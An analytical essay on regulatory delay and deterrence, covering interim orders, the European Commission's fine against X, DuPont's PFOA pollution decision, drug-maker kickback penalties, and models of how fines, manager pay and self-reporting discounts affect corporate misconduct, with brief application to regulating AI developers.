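The best defence of delay is that due process prevents wrongful shutdowns. Officials can misread evidence, and early evidence is often misleading. Makena's first trial suggested a large benefit, but a trial nearly four times the size did not find it. A small early study can just as easily make a safe product look dangerous. Bracewell describes Denka as the only US producer of neoprene, which is used in medical devices and car parts, so a mistaken shutdown would also have hurt people outside the dispute.

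A law-firm analysis on JD Supra cited the length of the Makena case as evidence that manufacturers will probably get an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing an approval. Companies are more likely to invest in new products if they expect a fair hearing.

A regulator can compare the harm from leaving a harmful product in use with the loss from stopping a harmless one. Suppose it has some evidence against a product and expects to need T months to reach a final decision. Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, and H the net harm it does each month if it is. If the product is harmless, stopping it means losing benefits of C each month, plus a one-off loss of F from closing and restarting.

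Expected harm from waiting = p × H × T

Expected harm from a mistaken stop = (1 − p) × (C × T + F)

An interim order makes sense when the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected harm from stopping the product. Suppose a harmful product does 10 units of harm a month (H), while stopping a harmless one does 4 units a month (C) plus a one-off 24 units (F). Let p be the probability that the product is harmful. If the final decision is 24 months away, waiting does 240p units of expected harm and stopping does 120(1 − p), so the regulator should stop the product if it thinks p is above one third. If the decision is only three months away, the threshold rises to about 55%, because the one-off harm is now large compared with the harm that a short stop would prevent.

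A slow regulator should be more willing than a fast one to issue interim orders, but the procedures that slow it down may also make it reluctant to act before they are complete.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If H is 100 instead of 10, a probability of about 5% is enough to justify a stop over 24 months. But a regulator that acted whenever the probability was exactly 5% would stop 19 harmless products for every harmful one. Companies would have good reason to object, and courts might start refusing the orders. The numbers are also much harder to estimate for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon than for a drug with trial data.

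A regulator can reduce the harm from a mistaken stop by issuing an order that expires after a few weeks unless renewed, or one that limits a product without removing it. The two sides in the Denka case disagreed about which kind of order the government wanted. The Justice Department said it was trying to make Denka greatly reduce its emissions, while Bracewell said the EPA wanted to close the plant. If the order had been a mistake, cutting emissions would have done much less harm than closing the plant.

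An interim order that takes a product off the market also changes who benefits from delay. While the product stays on sale, its maker gains from every extension of the case, and a penalty that arrives years later costs it less in today's money. Once sales stop, the maker has a reason to resolve the case quickly. The regulator may then have less reason to hurry, so an expiry date on the order is useful.

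The argument for waiting also assumes that more time will improve the decision. The SEC could have become nearly certain of Madoff's fraud by making a phone call, so waiting added nothing. For Makena, better evidence was more than ten years away. FDA officials argued that keeping the drug on the market in the meantime would expose women to serious risks without a demonstrated benefit and probably hinder research on better treatments.

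### How fast the European Commission moves

Nobody yet knows how long a contested case under the AI Act will take. The best guide so far is probably the European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data.

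The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives the dates of each step.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of proceedings to preliminary findings | 18 December 2023 – 12 July 2024 | 207 |
| Preliminary findings to X's reply | 12 July 2024 – 26 September 2024 | 76 |
| X's reply to the final decision | 26 September 2024 – 5 December 2025 | 435 |
| Total | | 718 |

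X's right to see and answer the evidence accounts for only about a tenth of the time, even though the Commission extended the deadline twice. X's lawyers spent five days reviewing the Commission's files and later received another 33 documents. About 60% of the time came after X replied. In February 2025, five months into that period, X asked for feedback on its arguments, and the Commission answered that it was still investigating.

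Some of those 435 days were necessary. The Commission had to answer X's arguments in a decision of around 180 pages that it knew it might have to defend in court. It also had to deal with changes to X's corporate structure. Even so, the usual defence of delay doesn't explain most of the time taken. Giving X less time to reply would have saved little, but more staff or a deadline for the Commission might have saved months.

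The decision did not end the conduct straight away. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*. By July 2026 X had changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium". That month the Commission accepted the plan and gave X six months to carry it out, followed by an independent audit, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. If X uses the full six months, it will finish in January 2027, about 37 months after the case opened.

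X's appeal, filed in February 2026 (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026), also continues. That September, the US Justice Department asked to support X at the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. Political pressure can therefore also come from a government with no authority over the regulator.

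Leading AI developers released new models every few months in 2026. A developer that released one every four months would release five more during a 718-day case. If the Commission had opened a case against a model on 2 August 2026, the day it gained its enforcement powers, it would reach a decision in July 2028 at the same speed.

The X case may overstate the delay because it was the first of its kind, and officials can reuse what they learned. But it was arguably the easier part of a larger investigation into X, which the Commission still hadn't finished in July 2026. Investigators could see what a blue checkmark looked like and test whether the advertising archive worked. Showing that an AI developer failed to reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe would probably be harder. The Commission's power to order interim measures matters partly because the full process could outlast the model.

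### Whether to bind the model or the company

If an order to withdraw one AI model takes two years, the developer may already have retired that model. The order would then stop nothing, even if the developer's current model had the same fault. An order limited to one model is still clear, and anyone can check whether the developer has obeyed it. It also fits the evidence, since officials will have tested that model and not its successors.

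Makena's generic versions contained the same drug, so the evidence against Makena applied to them too, and the FDA withdrew approval of all of them on the same day. AI regulators have a harder problem because evidence against one model may not apply to a new one, which may have lost the fault or acquired a worse one.

An order about a company's practices would outlast any single model. It might require the developer to test every new model for a particular danger before release, or to keep a safeguard in place until outside evaluators agree that it is unnecessary. The X decision similarly covers how the company labels accounts, archives advertisements and treats researchers, so X can't escape it by updating its software.

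Compliance is harder to judge when an order requires tests but doesn't specify them in detail. A developer could run the tests badly, as SEC examiners did when they investigated Madoff, and still claim to have obeyed. A detailed order is easier to enforce but may be out of date within a year. This is a reason to specify the result where possible, as an emissions limit does for a factory, and let the developer choose the method.

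A sensible combination would be an interim order against the model and a final order about the practice. The final order could also cover later models until the developer shows that those models don't have the fault. That would put the burden of proof on the developer and keep the product off the market while the question is open, whereas Makena stayed on the market during its case. A mistaken order should usually do only modest harm, because the developer can run the test before release. If there is no reliable test for the fault, though, the order could block a safe model indefinitely.

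The AI Act seems to allow part of this. A request to comply with the Act's duties could include changes to how a provider assesses every new model with systemic risk. Whether a request could cover unreleased models is untested.

A regulator also has to name the right company in its order. During the X case, the Commission extended its proceedings to Musk and every entity he controls, and X later changed its corporate structure. The Commission addressed its final decision to Musk and three companies, and took about eleven pages of it to explain who provides X in the EU.

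## When breaking the law pays: DuPont and PFOA

Dragging out a case also lowers the real cost of a fine. A fine due in thirty years costs a company far less than the same fine today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. If the company also has a good chance of never paying, breaking the law can be profitable even when the fine would be enormous.

The standard model of this choice is in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A profit-seeking firm would therefore break the law when

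B > p × (L + R)

where B is its gain, p is the probability that someone catches it and makes it pay, L is the legal cost (such as fines and damages) and R is the business it loses through a worse reputation. If payment is T years away and the firm discounts future money at a rate r, the condition becomes

B > p × (L + R) / (1 + r)^T

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose a violation earns a firm $10 million and carries a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty. If the firm would pay immediately, the expected penalty is $20 million and the violation loses money. If payment is 20 years away and the discount rate is 10%, the present value of the expected penalty is only about $3 million, so the violation is profitable.

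### Prices and sanctions

A price is the cost of doing something permitted, while a sanction punishes something forbidden. The terms come from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). For example, according to Living Economics, an economics website, many people see a parking fine as the cost of a convenience, but a fine for drunk driving as punishment for something nobody should do.

A price can work well if it covers all the harm and the firm has to pay it, because the firm will then go ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm. Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, rejects the view that penalties are just prices under another name, including the argument that the two are equivalent in practice because both attach costs to actions.

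The distinction matters morally, since people who drink polluted water never agreed to sell their health. But a firm that cares only about profit will make the same calculation whatever anyone calls the payment. A sanction will change its behaviour only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or if it includes something the firm can't pay to avoid, such as an order to stop.

### The choice in 1984

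From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from lawsuits to trace what DuPont knew and when. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had eye and nostril defects. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not alert the authorities or nearby residents.

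In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected local tap water and found PFOA in it. The company then had evidence that its chemical was reaching the public, but it kept using PFOA for another 29 years. Outsiders began to learn of the problem only in the early 2000s.

Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to reduce emissions, or keep using it without one. They expected the legal and medical departments to favour stopping. They chose to continue without the incinerator, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

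Shapira and Zingales estimated the value of DuPont's options in 1984 dollars. DuPont's managers thought replacing PFOA would put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk, or about $1.1 billion in present value. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value.

They estimate the health costs at $369 million or more. That figure covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and the six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. It leaves out environmental damage and places no separate value on the suffering of people who were ill.

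On these figures, Teflon was worth more than its health costs, so stopping production wasn't clearly better for society. But the incinerator would have let DuPont keep the profits, and would have been worth building if it prevented just 5% or so of the health costs.

The health estimate depends heavily on kidney cancer, which accounts for about 78% of the annual cost in an earlier working paper, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017). Without kidney cancer, the total would be about $75 million, still four times the cost of the incinerator.

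DuPont argued at a 2017 trial that it had decided against incinerating PFOA because doing so might release another toxic chemical. The working paper reports that company documents gave cost as a reason and included plans for an incinerator that would avoid such a release.

### What the sanctions were worth in 1984

To find out whether the decision was good for shareholders, Shapira and Zingales compared the cost of the incinerator with what DuPont eventually paid. They discounted the payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. The table shows each payment with a known value, discounted at that rate.

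| Year | Payment | Amount ($ million) | Value in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine from West Virginia's environmental regulator | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | 107 | 15.0 |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 49.1 |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury lawsuits | 670 | 30.6 |
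| | Total | 1,144 | 97 |

The total rounds to $100 million. The incinerator would have cost 19% of that, so building it would have saved shareholders money only if DuPont's chance of having to pay was above 19%. Stopping production made no financial sense at any probability, because it would have cost $1.1 billion, much more than even a certain loss of $97 million.

The 2017 settlement was the largest payment, but discounted to 1984 it is worth only about $31 million. The 2005 payments make up about two thirds of the discounted total. The paper's introduction treats $1 billion in 2017 as equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but this is only a rough equivalence. At a 9.8% discount rate, the 1984 value would be about $46 million.

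The settlement with the EPA is worth $2.3 million, about an eighth of the cost of the incinerator, and it was for failing to report information, not for the emissions. Most of DuPont's other costs were for compensation and medical checks, so the company faced very little that the government intended as punishment.

If DuPont had instead paid the same $1.14 billion in full five years after the decision, the payments would have been worth about $717 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 2.6%. The incinerator would then have been worth building even if DuPont had thought it had a 95% chance of getting away with the pollution.

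A delay of a few years matters much less. At the same discount rate, the 718 days that the European Commission spent on its case against X would reduce the value of a fine by about 17%. So discounting alone is unlikely to make fines on AI developers cheap unless the harm first stays hidden for a long time.

### How likely DuPont was to pay

Nobody knows what probability DuPont's executives had in mind in 1984. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19% because the company ended up paying only after four unlikely events:

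- A family connection led the Tennants, farmers whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill, to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He knew how to find a passing reference to PFOA in tens of thousands of documents.
- DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers stored them and that opponents could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a hazardous substance claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were ill.
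- Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on research, paying residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions. This produced the study that linked PFOA to the six diseases and made the 2017 settlement possible.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But this is the probability of only one route to a large payment. A different lawyer might have found the documents, or another group of scientists might have done the study. The events were also not entirely independent, since the money for the study came from a lawsuit that relied on the new legal claim. DuPont could also have paid a smaller amount if fewer than four of the events had happened.

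The evidence that chemical companies rarely reported risks is more convincing. In 1991 the EPA offered them a limited amnesty for late reports and received 11,000, four times as many as it had received in the previous fifteen years. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected that most evidence of chemical risks would never reach the EPA.

### Changing the assumptions

The 19% figure depends on several debatable assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

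| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The incinerator runs for 28 years | 15% |
| The discount rate is 13.5% | 27% |
| Half the payments were for pollution before 1984 | 39% |
| Lost reputation costs as much as the legal payments | 10% |
| DuPont pays another $4.5 billion in 2025 | 10% |

The $18.8 million estimate seems to include the cost of running the incinerator forever. DuPont used PFOA for only about 28 more years, which would lower the cost to about $15 million.

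The discount rate matters more. A short-term interest rate is an odd choice for discounting payments decades away, and ten-year government bonds yielded 13.5% at the time. At that rate, the present value would have been about $12 million for the cost of the incinerator and only about $43 million for the payments.

The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have saved DuPont the entire bill, but the plant had been releasing PFOA since 1951, and an incinerator could not have undone the earlier pollution. Nobody has worked out how much of the bill was for that pollution, so the half in the table is only an illustration. Shapira and Zingales add in their 2017 working paper that a large project to reduce emissions could have alerted the public and led to claims over past pollution. Cleaning up might therefore have increased DuPont's legal risk.

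Other changes make the incinerator look better. The 19% figure leaves out the cost of a damaged reputation, although executives discussed the company's image. It also stops in 2017, although DuPont's liability for PFAS continued. But a $1 billion payment in 2025 is worth only about $22 million when discounted to 1984. Halving the break-even probability would take about $4.5 billion in 2025, counting only payments that the incinerator could have prevented.

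The calculation also uses the sanctions DuPont actually paid, which executives could not have known in 1984. They may have expected to pay less, or feared something worse, since asbestos lawsuits have bankrupted large companies. The strongest warning in the documents came later, in a 1992 letter suggesting that PFOA could become DuPont's "biggest tort issue" (its largest source of claims for damages).

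None of these changes makes the decision look clearly bad for shareholders, unless executives thought they were more likely to pay than the evidence from 1991 suggests. This doesn't prove that they decided by comparing these costs. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, although it left out important evidence. Some executives may have believed this, perhaps because it was convenient.

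### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation all failed

Governments rely on more than one safeguard against pollution. If regulators are slow, victims can sue, and if the courts are slow, customers can buy from another company. In this case, all three safeguards depended on information that DuPont controlled.

DuPont made people less likely to find out about PFOA, and they couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of. One of its lawyers ran workshops on what not to write down about PFOA, and the company numbered the copies of a 1994 memo so that it could collect and shred them. When scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Once the lawsuits began, motions, appeals and internal investigations helped delay the largest payment until about sixteen years after the information started to come out.

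Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could not require tests or restrict a chemical already in use, such as PFOA, unless it had evidence of a substantial risk. The companies that made or used the chemical held most of that evidence. They had to report a substantial risk, but they could argue that what they had found wasn't substantial yet. DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect.

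When PFOA levels near the plant exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, the company worked to change the guideline. DuPont and a regulator jointly appointed a team, which raised the acceptable level to 150 parts per billion. The head of the team destroyed her notes, but a judge ordered a search of her computer, and the recovered files showed that she had originally favoured 1 part per billion.

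DuPont also hired former regulators. It recruited Michael McCabe, who had been the EPA's deputy administrator until 2001, and then his successor, Linda Fisher. In West Virginia, the official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting company that DuPont paid to carry it out. Three lawyers who had worked on PFOA for DuPont joined the state regulator.

These moves are consistent with regulatory capture but don't prove it. Some studies find that officials who hope for a job in industry enforce the rules more strictly, to demonstrate their skill. Shapira and Zingales are more concerned about this case because a chemist at the state regulator may have had few possible employers nearby other than DuPont, and because DuPont hired senior EPA officials to handle communications with their former colleagues, not to test chemicals.

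Concern for reputation did little to discipline the people in charge. By 2003, when the national press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. A study of the case found no press coverage that linked the other ten to the pollution. The local press depended on DuPont for advertising, and neighbours shunned the Tennants for suing the area's largest employer.

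A single case can't show how often pollution pays. The study focuses on DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a strong scientific reputation and enough money to comply. That makes the case more worrying, but such a detailed study was possible only because DuPont lost control of its documents. Companies that successfully concealed a problem are missing from the evidence.

DuPont also behaved differently when the public was watching. In 1988, amid international concern that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, it voluntarily gave up making them. The working paper makes a similar comparison with plane crashes, where the harm is immediate and investigators can quickly establish who was responsible. The DuPont calculation is most relevant to harms that are slow, spread over many people and hard to trace.

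### Making concealment and delay less profitable

Courts could remove much of the benefit of delay by charging interest. Prejudgment interest compensates victims for the time between the start of their claim and the judgment, but many US states cap it and most courts don't compound it. Shapira and Zingales want courts to award it more readily, compound it and consider setting the rate at the company's cost of borrowing. If the interest rate equalled the company's discount rate, the company would gain nothing by delaying payment.

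This would have helped less in DuPont's case than the calculation implies, because interest would have started only when each resident had a claim, which for many was long after 1984. Interest also makes no difference if nobody sues.

Rewards for whistleblowers could make the first lawsuit come sooner. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. The paper proposes a similar right for pollution. Many people at DuPont knew about PFOA, and one later said he had kept quiet to protect the pay that supported his family. The paper's guess is that a reward of tens of millions of dollars would have persuaded someone to speak. Letting that person sue directly would also help if the regulator was slow or captured by the industry.

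There is some evidence that one insider can be enough. A 3M employee reported concerns about PFOA to the regulator, and the report led 3M to announce that it would stop making the chemical. That announcement alerted Bilott to PFOA.

The paper also suggests taxing confidential settlements, because a victim who accepts money for silence leaves other victims uninformed. Courts could order companies to pay for research into the risks they create. When a company destroys evidence, a judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, as the judge did with DuPont.

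A more ambitious proposal is to make companies prove that persistent chemicals, which don't break down in the environment, are safe before using them. A company would then lose money until the safety question was settled, as a drug maker does before approval. Europe has been more cautious than the US but has not solved its PFAS problem. Its regulators still need substantial evidence that a chemical persists, and industry groups lobby against restrictions on chemicals in common use.

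Shapira and Zingales warn in *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?*, a short summary of their 2017 paper, that much larger fines could bankrupt the few companies that are caught and weaken political support for environmental protection.

Their main objection is that Becker's model takes the probability of punishment as fixed, while a real firm can spend money to reduce it. The working paper therefore changes the condition for breaking the law to

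B > the minimum of p(e) × [L(e) + R(e)] + C(e)

where e is the effort the firm puts into avoiding punishment and C(e) is what that effort costs. The firm chooses the level of effort that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. A larger penalty makes it worth spending more on lawyers, secrecy and delay. If a regulator doubles the penalty and the firm responds by halving its chance of paying, the expected penalty stays the same, and the public is less likely to find out about the harm.

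## Whether larger fines change the calculation

US authorities have penalised drug companies hundreds of times, sometimes for billions of dollars, and many of the companies broke the law again. Either the fines were still too small or fines were the wrong tool, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Kickbacks and 2.2% of sales

US law bars drug makers from paying doctors, pharmacies or other providers for prescribing drugs that federal health programmes cover. Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*, searched Justice Department press releases and found 64 cases in which a manufacturer resolved allegations of such kickbacks, all through settlements. The median time from alleged misconduct to settlement was 3.8 years.

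*Drug company penalties for paying kickbacks to doctors* (Silverman, 2026) reports full data for 46 of the cases. In those cases, the companies paid nearly $10.25 billion, about 2.2% of the $458.6 billion in US sales of the drugs concerned over the years of the alleged violations. The proportion was even lower for Teva, which agreed to pay $425 million over Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug. That was about 1.1% of the $37 billion the drug brought in during ten years of alleged kickbacks.

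The researchers suggested that companies see such penalties as a cost of doing business. The 2.2% figure alone doesn't prove this, because sales are not profit and patients would have bought much of the medicine without any kickbacks. The relevant comparison is between the penalties and the extra profit from the kickbacks.

Suppose a company keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar of sales, since most pills cost little to make. A penalty of 2.2% of sales cancels the gain from kickbacks if they generated 2.8% of sales (0.022 / 0.8). If they generated 10%, the company kept nearly three quarters of the gain. And if it had expected to pay the penalty in only one case out of three, kickbacks would have been worthwhile if they generated more than about 0.9% of sales. These figures leave out lawyers' fees and the kickbacks themselves, but they suggest that the payments didn't need to be very effective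 to be profitable.

The study also has no comparison group. It covers only companies that settled, so it can't show how many others obeyed the law for fear of a fine, or whether a penalty of 10% of sales would have deterred the ones that did settle. Most of the settlements date from 2020 or earlier, which might be a sign of deterrence. But Reshma Ramachandran, one of the researchers, told Silverman that investigations usually become public only when they end, so more cases may still emerge.

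Breaking a disclosure rule may cost a company little. Since 2014, drug makers have had to report their payments to doctors in a public database. The drug maker Veloxis recently settled for $46 million, including $1.55 million for breaking the disclosure rules. The $1.55 million was a record for such a breach, and the settlement was only the Justice Department's third to include one, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ's $46M Veloxis Settlement Signals Deeper Scrutiny of Pharma Referral Arrangements* (2026).

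### Companies that settle again and again

From 1991 to 2021, drug makers reached 482 settlements with US federal and state governments, worth $62.3 billion in total, according to *Thirty-One Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Abrams and Wolfe, 2024), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen. Forty-one companies settled with the federal government more than once, led by Pfizer with 15 settlements and Novartis with 12.

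These numbers are hard to interpret because a company with fifty drugs has more opportunities to break the law than a company with one, and a settlement may concern conduct that ended before the previous settlement. A better test is whether a company started a new violation after settling an earlier one, which a count of settlements can't show.

Repeated violations aren't inevitable, though. UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices* describes a study in which 85% of large drug companies paid penalties over 13 years, but four paid none. Denis Arnold, who led the study, takes this as evidence that a large drug company can operate within the law, although some of the four may have broken it without being caught.

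Even a fine that ends the misconduct may not end the harm. In 2009 Eli Lilly reached a large federal settlement over marketing the antipsychotic olanzapine for uses the FDA had not approved. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* found no major fall in prescribing for those uses afterwards. The researchers suggest that Lilly's marketing practices may have continued. Doctors may also have kept prescribing the drug out of habit.

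### Purdue Pharma's two guilty pleas

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, broke the law again after being penalized. In 2007 the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug's addiction risk and paid $634.5 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Felonies Over OxyContin Sales*. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further crimes, which had begun in May 2007 and continued until at least March 2017.

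The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* sets out what the company admitted. Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective programme to keep its opioids out of the illegal market, even though it was selling to more than 100 healthcare providers it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market. It also paid two doctors to prescribe more of its opioids.

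The DEA already had a stronger tool than a fine, because it set quotas on how much Purdue could manufacture. Purdue gave the agency misleading prescription data to get larger quotas. A bigger fine in 2007 might have made executives more cautious, but the DEA would still have depended on Purdue for the evidence, as the EPA depended on DuPont.

Purdue's second penalty, a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, was nearly nine times its first. But Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and the plea agreement required it to pay only $225 million of the forfeiture in cash. The government was willing to count money going to states and local authorities toward the rest of the forfeiture. Collecting the full $5.5 billion would have left less for the people Purdue had harmed.

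A judge sentenced Purdue Pharma in April 2026, nine years after the period covered by its plea. The sentence cleared the way for a $7.4 billion bankruptcy settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). Purdue ceased operations that week and became a nonprofit focused on treating opioid addiction, as NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* reported. Purdue had survived a smaller penalty that it could afford, then reoffended. It could no longer pay the much larger penalty by the time the government imposed it.

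### Where fines improve compliance

Fines seem to work better against ordinary water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection, while sanctions other than fines had no detectable effect. Plants covered by the Clean Water Act generally have to measure and report their own discharges, so regulators can often find violations in the plants' own reports.

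The choice of target matters too. Shimshack and Ward (2019) estimated that an extra sanction under the Clean Water Act deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at plants that rarely break the rules. The difference arose because the threat took few sanctions to maintain at those plants, not because they were more sensitive to it. This is a reason to make penalties credible early, before violations become routine.

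The EPA aims for its fines to remove the gain from breaking the law, but many still don't. Atkinson tested this in *Profiting from Pollution* by applying the EPA's method for calculating the gain to civil court cases under the Clean Air Act against factories, power plants and other fixed sources.

The method treats late compliance as an interest-free loan. Suppose a plant should have installed a filter in 2000 but installed it in 2010 for $1 million.

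1. Construction costs rose over the decade, so the filter would have cost about $708,000 in 2000.
2. The company could instead have invested $426,000 in 2000 and had $1 million by 2010.
3. By waiting, it saved the difference of $282,000 in 2000.
4. With ten years of returns, that saving was worth about $662,000 in 2010.

If the penalty is less than $662,000, the company is better off for having broken the law. Atkinson found that this was true in 36% of cases and in almost every large one. In all of these cases, the EPA had the legal power to impose a bigger penalty. Atkinson estimates in one place that total penalties would need to be four times as large to remove the gains, and in another that they would need to be five times as large.

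The copper company ASARCO paid $13.5 million in penalties and local projects over a smelter in Arizona, but gained about $32.6 million by delaying compliance, leaving it $19.1 million ahead. That estimate counts only the four years between the EPA's complaint and the settlement. ASARCO had been out of compliance since 2005 and did not fully comply until 2019. Counting the whole period and the higher final cost of the compliance work, Atkinson puts the gain at up to $185 million.

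ASARCO profited overall from its violation even though the EPA caught it, so unlike DuPont, it didn't need a good chance of avoiding payment. The settlement's requirement that ASARCO clean up the smelter ended the violation, eight years after the EPA's investigation in 2011.

### How shareholders can offset a fine

A regulator could raise fines until they exceed the gain from misconduct. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) examines what happens if fines rise but remain below that gain. Its model assumes that shareholders want the most profitable outcome, legal or not, and set the manager's pay to achieve it.

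The manager divides the company's resources between a beneficial activity and misconduct. If b is the share that goes to the beneficial activity and m the share that goes to misconduct, then in their main example

Profit = 4√b + 3√m − fine

Harm to society = 15√m

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either activity brings in less than the last. Without a fine, profit is highest when m is 0.36, which gives a profit of 5 and harm of 9. Because the manager dislikes effort, shareholders offer the manager 0.4% of profits, which is just enough to get all the company's resources used.

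Now the government imposes a fine of 0.4√m. Misconduct pays the manager less, so the manager does less of it, and harm falls to about 7.7. But the manager now leaves some resources idle, so shareholders raise the manager's share to 0.42%. The manager puts those resources back to use, and harm rises to 8.2. The fine still reduces harm, but the pay rise undoes roughly a third of the reduction.

If the fine is 3√m or more, misconduct is no longer profitable and shareholders have no reason to encourage it. The model therefore supports large fines but gives reason for caution about moderate increases, especially when the fine is a flat amount.

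Suppose the company pays a flat fine of 0.25 whenever misconduct exceeds a legal limit. If the limit is 0.15, breaking it would earn the company only about 0.15 in extra profit, so it obeys and does 5.8 units of harm. If the government tightens the limit to 0.05, obeying would cost the company more than the fine, so it pays the fine. Misconduct returns to 0.36 and harm rises to 9 units. A stricter rule can therefore increase harm unless the penalty rises with it.

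Fining the manager personally looks more promising, though shareholders can offset the fine by promising to pay it themselves or by buying insurance. In the example, a fine of 0.04 is twice the manager's pay. If shareholders instead offset it by giving the manager a larger share of profits, they would have to give up 0.44, about eleven times the fine.

Companies and their insurers commonly cover the liability of directors and executives. Boeing's insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit against its directors over the 737 Max, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to cover its directors and executives as far as Delaware law allows. The law excludes deliberate crimes, but Admati and colleagues note that the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, which is rare. They conclude that criminal liability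 for leaders may be the strongest deterrent, because a company can't serve a prison sentence on its chief executive's behalf. However, proving that a particular executive intended a crime is difficult.

The numbers in this model are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The paper doesn't show that boards adjust pay this precisely after a fine, and a board may not even know about the misconduct. A company's leaders may also refuse to break the law for moral reasons, though the paper predicts that a company that cares only about profit will avoid hiring such people.

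### Discounts for companies that confess

If misconduct is hard to detect, a government can offer a lower penalty to companies that report themselves. In May 2025 the head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division announced that the division would not charge companies that voluntarily report their misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem. In 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan went further. A company that reports fraud to them can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture even if senior leaders were involved or the press had already exposed the fraud, provided it makes reasonable efforts to compensate victims.

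Admati and colleagues added self-reporting to their model. In each period, the government has a 40% chance of discovering the misconduct. When it does, it takes a fixed share of everything the company has earned from misconduct so far. A company that confesses first gets a discount but has to stop. The table shows the total expected harm.

| Share of the gains that the full fine takes | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
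|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

A discount for confessing ends the misconduct sooner, but a company that expects to pay less does more harm in each period before it confesses. When fines are fairly high, the extra harm outweighs the benefit of stopping earlier. When fines are low, the discount helps slightly, but raising the fine would help much more. Even with a 90% discount, the highest fine in the table leads to less harm than either of the lower fines.

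In this model, discounts can be less useful when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 5% instead of 40% and the fine takes two thirds of the gains, a 50% discount raises harm from about 25 to 34. The company can safely wait twelve periods before confessing.

The best argument for discounts is that they save investigators' time. Admati and colleagues acknowledge this point and attribute it to the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. If a company faces a 20% chance of a $100 million fine, the government can offer to settle for just under $20 million in return for a confession. The company still has almost the same reason to obey the law, and investigators can work on something else. This argument supports a discount that matches the company's chance of escaping punishment, which is much less generous than a promise of no fine at all.

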